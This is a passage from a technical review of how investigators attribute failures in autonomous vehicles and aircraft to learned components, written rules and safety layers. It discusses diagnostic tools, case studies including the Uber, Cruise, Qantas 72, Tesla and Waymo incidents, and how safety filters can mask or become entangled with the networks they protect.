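ROCAS failed on two types of accident. In one, another vehicle hit the stationary car from the side or from behind. In the other, the car had no feasible route to its destination and strayed into a kerb or roadside plants. Feng and colleagues attribute both to missing features, so there was no setting for ROCAS to identify as the cause.

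A safety layer could make this bias worse. It adds readable numbers, such as the assumed braking strength or the size of the safety margin, while the network stays as hard to read as before. Suppose a network often misjudges distances, and a larger margin would have prevented each crash. A tool that can vary the margin but not the network's behaviour will identify the margin as the cause every time. The tool's success rate may rise when engineers add the layer, because there are more settings that could prevent a crash, even if its diagnoses are no more accurate.

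A fair test would therefore need some crashes known to be caused by the network, and a tool that can change the network's responses as well as the settings. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues' method for the underpowered car changes the responses, but its result was far less specific than a single threshold.

### Diagnosing an end-to-end model

Feng and colleagues state that, for an end-to-end system, their tool can identify only the object that triggered the accident, not a module or a setting. If LAV had been end-to-end, the tool would have identified only the red truck.

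In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) diagnose failures in end-to-end models to retrain them. They began with 27 failures that experts had explained, and sorted the keywords from those explanations into three groups, foreground, background and weather. For each new failure, GPT-4o, which accepts images and text, receives the views from six cameras with the planned path drawn in. It chooses a group and then describes the cause in more detail. Its choice of group matched the experts' about 92% of the time.

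That is slightly higher than HINT's score on real bugs, but an investigator learns much less from a correct answer here, because "weather" describes the scene rather than what went wrong in the system. The label could apply to a model that failed to detect a car in the rain or to one that detected the car and still planned a path into it.

An explanation that agrees with an expert's may not be correct either. Ma and colleagues count a failure when the model's planned path would bring the car too close to another road user or a barrier. Much of their testing uses nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, in which the car never follows the planned path. Yet in one example, the expert and GPT-4o both partly attribute the collision to a slippery road. Tyre grip can hardly explain why a path the car never drove would hit another vehicle. Poor visibility, which they also mention, is more plausible.

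Even so, the diagnoses were useful for repair. Ma and colleagues generated new training videos and fine-tuned an end-to-end model called UniAD on them. Videos that targeted the diagnosed causes reduced its average collision rate from 0.31% to 0.19%, while videos that did not target them left it unchanged. After three rounds, failures in one set of scenes had fallen from 22 to 14, including four new ones. An engineer who can retrain the whole model may therefore make progress without knowing which part of the process went wrong, but a regulator asking "how or why" the car failed would learn much less.

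End-to-end design only partly explains why the categories are coarse. UniAD also outputs the objects it detects and the movements it predicts, and Ma and colleagues include these in the images they give to GPT-4o. Different categories could separate failures in which UniAD detected the other vehicle from those in which it didn't. Their method instead sorts failures by features of the scene because the experts' explanations of the original 27 failures fell into those groups.

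*AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) adds readable parts to an end-to-end driving model. The model can drive directly, with the help of visual reasoning, or with a prediction of how the scene will change. It can also hand a task, such as giving way to an emergency vehicle, to a separate skill. After a failed training run, GPT-6 reviews these choices along with the car's path and the rules it broke. It then separates errors in choosing a driving mode or skill from errors in carrying out a skill. If a skill caused the failure, a coding agent revises the skill or the software that runs it, and the researchers review the changes.

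The final system completed 85% of routes with a perfect score in one version of a standard simulated benchmark, while the next best system in the comparison managed 77%. This is evidence that the whole process of diagnosis and revision produces a better driver, but it does not measure how often GPT-6 sorted the failures correctly. The categories also leave out faults inside the networks that all three driving modes share, which may explain some failures. The model failed at least once on 61 of 139 training routes, and on 32 of those each mode had failed at least once, so a different choice of mode might not have helped. As with ROCAS, a diagnosis that points to written code is easier to act on.

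### Contracts in ordinary software

Ordinary software provides a more direct test of whether written checks help people find faults. In design by contract, programmers give each method (a small named unit of code) a contract that the program can check as it runs. Le Traon, Baudry and Jézéquel, in *Design by Contract to improve Software Vigilance*, separate two possible benefits. Vigilance is how well a program detects that it has entered an erroneous state. Diagnosability concerns the effort then needed to locate the fault.

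The distinction applies to safety layers too. A layer that catches every dangerous command is highly vigilant, but its alarm may still do little to help engineers find the fault that produced the command.

Le Traon and colleagues, and later Briand and colleagues, experimented on small programs after making artificial changes to the code. In *On the Effectiveness of Contracts as Test Oracles*, Araujo, Briand and Labiche studied an industrial telecommunications system with real faults. They looked at two kinds of fault that are hard to trace because they depend on the timing of threads, which are strands of work that run at once. In a race condition, the result depends on which thread acts first. In a deadlock, threads wait for each other indefinitely.

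The contracts were very good at detecting these faults. Each detected fault was at most one method away from the point of detection, so a programmer had little code to search. This is the strongest evidence here that readable checks between components can shorten a diagnosis. The faults were real and came from a working system, but people wrote all the code, and the result applies only to faults that the contracts caught.

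Araujo and colleagues also explain how a check can report a fault in correct code. Suppose one thread asks a queue for its first item. The checking code runs while the queue is empty, so it sets the correct answer to "nothing". Before the thread continues, another thread adds an item. The first thread then correctly returns that item, but the check reports a violation. To prevent this, the researchers mark points in each method where no other thread can change the relevant data, and run the checks only there. A safety layer can make a similar mistake if it compares a command with a reading of the road from a different moment, so its record needs to include the time of each.

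Checks in driving software are rarely this close to the fault. In HINT's tests, up to five seconds could pass between the faulty behaviour and the visible failure, and by then other modules had acted on the error. A programmer can also state exactly what a queue should return, whereas a contract requiring perception to report every pedestrian could not be checked while driving unless another sensor or detector had noticed Molly.

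## What have investigations of real accidents established?

Researchers who plant a fault in a simulator can check a diagnosis against what they planted. After a real accident, investigators have no known cause to check against. The closest substitute is often a repair, which should stop the failure from recurring if the diagnosis was right. But investigators can interview people, read company documents and ask a manufacturer to rerun its software. Four of the cases below involve cars whose driving software has learned parts. The fifth involves an airliner with no learned components, so it tests whether hand-written systems are always traceable.

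### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car, a Volvo XC90, ran Uber's own driving software, which detected objects, classified them, predicted their paths and planned the car's movement in separate stages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the failure through those stages almost second by second.

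Developers usually use learned components to classify objects from lidar, radar and camera data. Written rules determined what the car did with each classification. When an object's class changed, the software treated it as a new object and ignored its earlier positions. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crossing, but could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

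| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Held about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
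| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The engineer in the Molly scenario could answer most of their questions from this record. The car detected something in good time but never classified it as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it also discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road, which is why its predictions stayed so poor.

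The last two rows come from a separate set of rules. Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could prevent the collision entirely without exceeding either limit. Otherwise, it alerted the operator and slowed the car gently.

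Because these limits are written numbers, a rough calculation can test what each one contributed, which nobody could do for the classifier. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 m from the woman. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. Removing only the delay, the more striking rule, would have achieved little, because with the limit on how fast braking could build up still in place, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

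The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. It was the closest thing the car had to an independent safety layer, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because there was no rule for which system's commands the brakes should follow. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

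None of this appears in the official probable cause, which was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no interaction, and her phone had been streaming video for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that could have prevented the crash.

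The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency, all of which it blamed on the company's safety culture. It also listed the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Elsewhere, in its findings, it criticised the braking rules and the decision to disable Volvo's system. Someone who read only the probable cause might conclude that the software had worked properly. If Volvo's simulation is right, disabling its automatic braking was probably as much a but-for cause as the operator's phone use.

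The investigation therefore reached all three levels of attribution, as far as an agency that does not assign blame can reach the third, but it did not fully explain how the software classified the woman. The NTSB writes that the software never classed her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crossing and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. It also writes that the software could identify pedestrians, and that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Neither statement explains why the classifier switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

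In a simulation of the crash, Uber's September 2018 software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had stopped erasing an object's history when its classification changed, started accounting for jaywalkers, and changed the braking rules. Because the simulation tested a new version of the whole system, it does not show which change would have saved her.

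### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In San Francisco, a car's response to a collision caused a second harm, whereas Uber's written rules had failed to prevent an impending one. On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran her over and stopped, then began to pull over with her pinned between its wheels, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

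Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause. Koopman (2024) analysed both reports and describes the law firm's 109-page report as largely about who knew what and who told whom. Exponent's 86-page report covers the technical causes, but the public version is redacted.

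IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before that car hit her. The robotaxi then hit her too, but misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this choice to the robotaxi having incorrectly identified the woman's location, which part of the robotaxi had hit her, and its own location.

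The car appears to have followed a fixed rule to pull over after a side impact. This rule makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers everyone behind it. But pulling over can do harm before the car reaches a safe stop, and here it was safe only if nobody was underneath the car. In contract terms, the pullover's assumption was false, so its verdict would be IDLE and the search would move on to the components that should have located the woman.

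The impact and the dragging need separate explanations. Exponent attributed the impact to the human driver, who had launched the woman into the robotaxi's path. That was also a but-for cause of the dragging, because otherwise the woman would not have been under the robotaxi. But the dragging also would not have happened if the robotaxi had stayed where it was. An investigator who asked only what caused the accident could correctly name the human driver and leave out the robotaxi's movement, which Cruise was able to fix.

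Fortune reports that Cruise first told some regulators something close to this, saying only that the robotaxi had stopped after hitting the woman. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, stating in part that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman records that many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and that it cut 24% of its workforce. So the most visible consequences followed from both the failure and how Cruise explained it. Accountability in ITU's sense, as a duty to explain, fits these events better than legal liability does.

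Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise's conduct quotes the company's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about discussions inside General Motors. Smith (2024) points out that both companies are clients of the firm. Exponent identified the stage that failed and the errors that led to the pullover, but the published findings do not establish why the software made those errors, or whether they came from learned components, written code or the sensors.

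### Qantas Flight 72, 2008

If learned components were the main obstacle to attribution, investigators should be able to trace failures completely in systems without them. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers abruptly pitched the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of three units that supply the aircraft with air and motion data began sending brief false values, or spikes, on all flight parameters. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data.

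The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too high, the wing loses lift, so the computers lower the nose to protect the aircraft. That was a reasonable response to the reading they received. The failure resembles the wall example, in which a faulty distance sensor caused the safety layer to do too little, except that here the false reading caused the flight computers to do too much.

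The computers received readings from all three units and had an algorithm to filter out false ones. The ATSB's interim report established that the other two units worked correctly and that the algorithm failed to filter some of the spikes. The final report, as quoted in the flyingpenguin blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, said the algorithm was generally very effective but could not manage multiple spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

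The investigators could identify a pattern of input that defeated the rule, and engineers could test the new algorithm on the same pattern. No finding about a learned component in these cases is nearly as precise. The interim report mentions two other occasions when a unit malfunctioned in a similar way but the aircraft did not pitch down. Those occasions make it less likely that the unit's fault was enough on its own to cause the accident, and they are consistent with an explanation that depends on the timing of the spikes.

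Investigators never determined why the unit sent false data. According to Australian Aviation, they concluded only that the spikes probably began with a "rare type of internal or external trigger event". Some people suspected interference from a nearby naval communication station, especially after a second Qantas aircraft had trouble with one of these units in the same area that December. The ATSB did not adopt that explanation.

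The case is evidence against treating rules as traceable and networks as untraceable. The spikes came from conventional equipment, and an inquiry of more than three years could not find their cause. Investigators did find the algorithm's weakness, which was in code that its designers could read. That weakness had contributed to no other known pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. A flaw in a written rule can be easy to explain once an accident has shown which input to look at, even if everyone who read the rule beforehand missed it.

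### Tesla in Katy, Texas, 2026

The Qantas investigators had to reconstruct how an algorithm processed a stream of data, but a much simpler record settled the first dispute about a crash in Katy, near Houston. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street, entered a house and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver had minor injuries. Fortune (2026) reports that he told police the self-driving software was on.

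The car was running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes but leaves the driver fully responsible. Tesla moved it to a single neural network with version 12, so the system in this case had about as little internal structure as a modern driving system can have. But the mechanism that mattered was a fixed rule that lets the driver override the software's control of speed by pressing the accelerator.

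The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July, cites data recovered from the car showing that the driver had overridden the software before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. It also confirms that he had engaged the software. He could therefore have been right that the software was on and still have made the car accelerate himself.

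The pedal record was enough to establish this without examining the network. It served as a boundary record between the driver and the software. The driver's command preempted the software's, and for that the car needed only a clear rule about whose command prevails and a log of the command that did, not a safety layer.

The record does not show why the driver pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the pedal was still down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A pedal held at 100% could mean that a driver wanted to go faster, mistook it for the brake, or lost consciousness with a foot on it. The pedal log would look much the same in each case, although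 the difference matters greatly to a court.

The preliminary report also omits what the software was planning to do at the end of the street, where the car had to turn right at a junction. If the software was going to slow and turn, the driver's override prevented a safe outcome. Engineers would also want to know if its plan was dangerous, even though the driver's command overrode it. A car that accepts full acceleration towards a house also raises a design question, regardless of who was pressing the pedal.

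In this case, an answer about who controlled the car soon became an answer about what caused the crash. Tesla gave its account within days. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published anything, according to Covering Katy, which also described the NTSB's findings as independent corroboration of Tesla's data. The NTSB is independent of Tesla, but both accounts rest on data from the same car. The Next Web's summary then said the NTSB had concluded that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. The preliminary report does not conclude this. In July, the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause and said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation.

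### Waymo and the school buses, 2025–26

The Waymo case involves no crash, but unlike the other cases, it includes a long series of similar failures before and after a repair. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo robotaxi had driven around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) defines the problem as traffic violations near school buses, particularly while children get on or off.

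Waymo soon gave an explanation in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The report describes a feature that keeps Waymo's cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had been in use for some time without causing trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

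This attribution is very specific. It names a feature, a change that set it off, and the first known event, on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The filing does not distinguish learned from hand-written parts of the software, so it is unclear which kind the feature and the new prediction method were. A safety layer that checked only for collisions would have had no imminent collision to prevent, even though the cars were breaking a traffic law.

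Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all the affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. Waymo told Axios that it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November.

If the priority feature was the reason the cars drove on, the repair, which disabled it near school buses, should have ended the incidents. A year later, NHTSA found that they had continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete. The query will assess the repair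 and look for the causes of the later incidents.

The incident rate could have fallen sharply even if a bare majority of incidents came after the repair. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, while nearly a year passed between that date and the query. At an unchanged rate, more than four in five incidents would have come after the repair. Judging whether the rate fell would require the number of incidents in each period and how often the cars encountered school buses in each. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total count as confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that the company had received no citations since March, but an incident can occur without a citation.

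The later incidents show that Waymo's repair did not remove every cause. There are at least three possible explanations. The repair may have failed to disable the behaviour in some situations, the behaviour may have had a second cause from the start, or something new may have begun to produce the same violation.

A remote assistant's wrong answer helps explain one later incident. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the stop.

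Waymo's recall filing doesn't cover this incident. The car drove on because it had asked a human assistant and received a wrong answer, not because it had determined that it was in the way, so a perfect repair of the priority feature would have changed nothing here. The logged question and answer make the immediate cause unusually clear, though they don't explain why the assistant answered wrongly or why the car needed to ask about a bus with strobing red lights. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these details in March. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB was also looking into an incident on 25 March.

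Repairs that appear to work need the same caution. Waymo's update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so even if the incidents had stopped, those improvements might have been the reason. A repair can also suppress a failure without correcting its cause. ROCAS, for example, raised a braking threshold but did not change the network's output for the red truck.

The test is even weaker when failures are rare. The Qantas pitch-down happened once in about 28 million flight hours. If that was the true rate and Airbus had changed nothing, there would still be roughly a 37% chance of no repeat in the next 28 million hours. Years of flying without a repeat could not confirm the diagnosis alone, so replaying the recorded spikes is a better test. School-bus encounters, by contrast, happen often enough for a wrong diagnosis to show up within months.

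### Reading the five cases together

| Case | Fixed mechanism involved | How far the explanation reached | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Rules on tracking history and emergency braking | Each step from detection to braking, and the company's management | Why the classifier kept changing its answer |
| Cruise | A pullover after a side impact | The misread collision and the errors behind it | Why the software made those errors |
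| Qantas 72 | The algorithm that filtered angle-of-attack data | The exact pattern of spikes that defeated it | Why the unit sent false data |
| Tesla | The accelerator's priority over the software | Who controlled the car's speed | Why the driver pressed the pedal, and what the software proposed |
| Waymo | None clearly identified | One cause according to Waymo, and a remote assistant's answer in one later incident | What caused the other later incidents |

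Investigators explained written rules most fully. For Uber's delay and the Qantas algorithm, they could state the condition under which the rule did harm and what a different rule would do. They described the outputs of Uber's classifier but gave no comparable explanation for them. This supports the view that fixed parts are easier to explain, but it may partly reflect which parts investigators can examine, just as ROCAS's findings reflected its search being limited to settings.

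Finding the part that failed was also easier than finding out why it failed. The NTSB established within a month who was accelerating the Tesla, and it had a remote assistant's exact answer seven weeks after the incident in Austin. Finding the reasons took far longer, when anyone found them at all, and the final Uber report took 20 months.

None of the five cases tests a safety layer with a guarantee that an investigator could use as a checklist. Uber had switched off the system that came closest. Cruise's pullover was a fallback with no published guarantee, and the Tesla evidence came from an override that most cars with driver assistance would have. The Qantas flight had fixed protections, but they applied to human pilots and conventional code. Counting the cases as successes and failures of one architecture would therefore be a mistake.

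They also differ in nearly everything else that affects an investigation. A government agency with access to the vehicle's data investigated the Uber and Tesla crashes. A consultancy hired by Cruise wrote the technical account of the Cruise crash, and Waymo explained its own first incidents. Accidents that kill someone or injure a hundred passengers draw more investigators than traffic violations do, and aviation has had decades longer to decide what an aircraft should record. The cases are well known partly because they were thoroughly documented, so they probably make attribution look easier than it is after an ordinary crash.

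## When does a safety layer hide the cause, and when is no single part at fault?

A safety layer gives investigators things to compare, such as what the network proposed and what the layer allowed. Some designs remove the differences between them or make those differences misleading. In some accidents, every part met its specification, so investigators will not find a failed part.

### When both parts use the same faulty reading

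In the sensor run at the wall, every distance reading was 5 m too long and the layer braked too late. If the network takes its distances from the same sensor, its log and the layer's will agree at every step, and an investigator could count one measurement as two confirmations.

Shared faults can cause most of the cases in which both parts fail. If the network and the layer each miss one obstacle in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same obstacle about once in a million encounters. If a fault in a shared lidar also blinds both once in 10,000 encounters, joint misses rise to about 101 in a million, 100 of them due to the lidar. An investigator who finds that both parts missed an obstacle should therefore start with whatever they have in common.

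In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues warn against claiming that components are diverse without proof that they are dissimilar enough. They also call for more research on how to identify common causes of failure in redundant learned components. Duplicate hardware does not guarantee that errors are caught. The Qantas aircraft had three data units, and false values from one still got through.

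### What Synergistic Simplex gains and loses by sharing

By design, Synergistic Simplex lets its safety layer use the driving model's lane estimates. Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverifiable output.

To test the effect of sharing, researchers recorded a simulated car's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the model had missed it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished one run in ten with the older layer, which had no lane information, and seven in ten with the new one. It hit nothing with either layer. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a layer and stopped every time with either one.

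The new layer protects less than the older one when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error has a 20% chance of causing a system failure directly, an obstacle error has a 90% chance, and a lane error has a 50% chance of corrupting the new layer. With both detectors wrong, the chance of a system failure is 20% with the older layer, 56% with the new one and 92% with no layer. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how much protection the new layer's reliance on lane detection could remove in the worst case. The experiments did not measure this loss because they assumed correct lanes and working sensors.

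Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use an output only if it is independent of the function the layer protects. They bar outputs from anything upstream of that function, such as a stage that prepares data for the obstacle detector. If the layer used the same prepared data, one fault in that stage could make both the detector and the layer miss an obstacle.

However, their definition of independence requires only that neither output feed into the other, so both can still have a common source. The driving model calculates lanes and obstacles from the same camera images and lidar data, so glare or a damaged sensor might corrupt both at once. The proof remains valid because it covers only cases where obstacle detection alone fails. But an investigator should not assume that the double failure is as rare as two unrelated faults happening together.

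### Masking: how a layer can hide a worsening network

A layer that works well also prevents the accidents that would have revealed faults in the network to engineers. Suppose the network used to start braking 60 m from the wall, at 4 m/s². From 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop, so it stopped 10 m short of the wall on both dry and wet roads. After a software update, the network starts braking at 45 m. On a dry road, the layer takes over once the car has slowed to about 11 m/s, brakes harder and stops it just in time, so nobody reports an incident. On a wet road, the brakes cannot deliver more than 4 m/s², so the layer cannot brake harder and the car hits the wall at 6.3 m/s.

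The crash log would correctly show that braking fell short of the layer's assumption. But the old network would have stopped the car on the same road, so the update was also a but-for cause. The evidence of the network's decline is in the logs of earlier, uneventful drives, which the company may not have kept.

Networks with similar success rates can differ greatly in how often they need a safety layer to intervene. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained networks to dock one simulated spacecraft with another while a layer limited the approach speed. With the layer on, networks that had been penalized for each intervention during training docked successfully in 88% of attempts, and networks trained without the penalty did so in 85%. The layer intervened about once per attempt on average for the penalized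 networks and 242 times for the others. The experiment did not follow a single network as it got worse, but counting interventions could also reveal such a decline.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) treats the size of each correction as a measure of how unsafe the proposed action was, available before anything has gone wrong. A carmaker could track this figure across software versions. A rise would not prove that the network had deteriorated, because the cars might have moved to harder roads or received a stricter safety layer.

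### Co-adaptation: when a network comes to rely on its layer

A network trained behind a layer may never learn to work without it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks, varying the task, learning algorithm, layer and random seed (the starting value for the random choices in training). They tested each network 100 times with the layer on and 100 times with it off. The table gives results for one learning algorithm and one type of layer, with ten networks in each row.

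| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with the layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The biggest drop, from 92% to 34%, came in two-dimensional docking without a penalty. Networks trained on the same task without a penalty, but with a layer that checked a predefined safe set, dropped only from 85% to 83%. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a layer always risks dependence, but that dependence forms only sometimes. Networks with identical designs and training methods could differ because of the random seed alone, so investigators may find no decision that explains why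 one became dependent and another did not.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found an even larger gap with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Controllers trained behind a safety filter, with a small penalty for corrections, scored 212.6 out of a possible 250 with the filter and 11.2 without it. Controllers trained with a penalty 100 times larger averaged 210.7 with or without the filter. But their results varied much more without it, and every group of controllers still broke the safety limits when the filter was off.

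Adding the filter only after training also lowers performance. Controllers trained without the filter or any penalty scored 222.1 on their own and 200.2 with the filter. On a real drone with the filter running, controllers trained with it did up to 20% better than these controllers. An engineer who tested the controller and the filter separately could have missed the problem.

Co-adaptation also changes what a logged proposal means. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the network's environment. If the network proposes action a in state s, the filter turns it into φ(s, a), and the network receives the reward for that action:

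r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Suppose the layer turns both "hold speed" and "accelerate" into full braking. Either proposal then earns the same reward as proposing full braking, so training does not favor the safe one. If the network proposes "hold speed" as the car approaches a wall, it may have learned that this proposal makes the car stop. The log therefore does not show that the network failed to detect the wall or planned to brake too late.

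A network's dependence on its safety layer need not be a defect if the layer is always present. Oh and colleagues prove that a network trained behind a perfect filter can perform as well as the best safe controller if it also runs behind that filter. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible safe set, and few real layers can calculate that set. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots trained to cooperate with their filter, but that filter is learned, so it is not a safety layer in the sense used here.

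Both approaches rely on using the same safety layer in training and in service. If a carmaker later updates the layer, the network may keep proposing actions that were harmless only with the old layer in place. After a crash, the new layer could pass every test, and the network could be identical to the one that had driven safely for years. The cause would be the decision to change the layer without retraining or retesting the network.

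### Switching: when each controller is safe alone

Two controllers can each bring a machine under control and still make it unstable by taking turns. Lu and Mo (2021), in *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee*, warn of this effect, and a small calculation shows how it works. Let x and y be two errors that a controller should reduce to zero, such as a car's sideways position and its heading. At each step:

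- Controller A halves both errors, then adds twice the old y to x.
- Controller B halves both errors, then adds twice the old x to y.

Both errors start at 1. With controller A alone, x rises to 2.5 after one step but falls to 0.04 after ten, while y falls to 0.001. Controller B does the same with x and y swapped. If they alternate at every step, the errors grow without limit:

| Steps | x | y |
|---|---|---|
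| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 25.0 | 105.7 |

Each controller enlarges one error before reducing it, and the switch happens when that error is largest. If each controller runs for five steps at a time, the errors shrink by about 60% per full cycle, but four steps is not quite enough for them to shrink.

The usual remedy is therefore a minimum dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for a delivery robot in which the verified controller can take over at any moment. It returns control only when the dwell time has passed and the next predicted state is safe.

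Testing cannot easily rule out every dangerous pattern. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a system that is stable under every repeating pattern of switches but unstable under some patterns that never quite repeat. This mathematical construction is not evidence that such systems are common, but it means investigators cannot clear a switching rule by replaying only repeating patterns.

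Blending the two controllers' commands avoids abrupt switches, but Jäger and colleagues (2026) warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. Suppose the network steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the backup steers 10 degrees right. An equal blend would send the vehicle straight into it. Either controller alone would have avoided the collision, so both are causes under the but-for test, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. An engineer, however, would fix the blending rule rather than either controller. The failure would be easy to diagnose from the log, but only if the log recorded both commands as well as their average.

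### Perrow and Leveson on accidents in whole systems

The blended commands are a simple example of an emergent failure, in which parts that each meet their own specification interact to cause harm. Larger systems have many more interactions, and perhaps nobody has listed them all.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably have accidents because of two properties. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand. Tight coupling means one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. In a complex but loosely coupled system, such as a university, people usually have time to sort out an unexpected combination of small failures. In a system with both properties, such failures can combine into an accident before anyone understands them.

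Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator on the control panel showed only the command to close it, not its actual position. Operators believed the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. A boundary record could mislead investigators in the same way if it listed the braking command but not how the car slowed.

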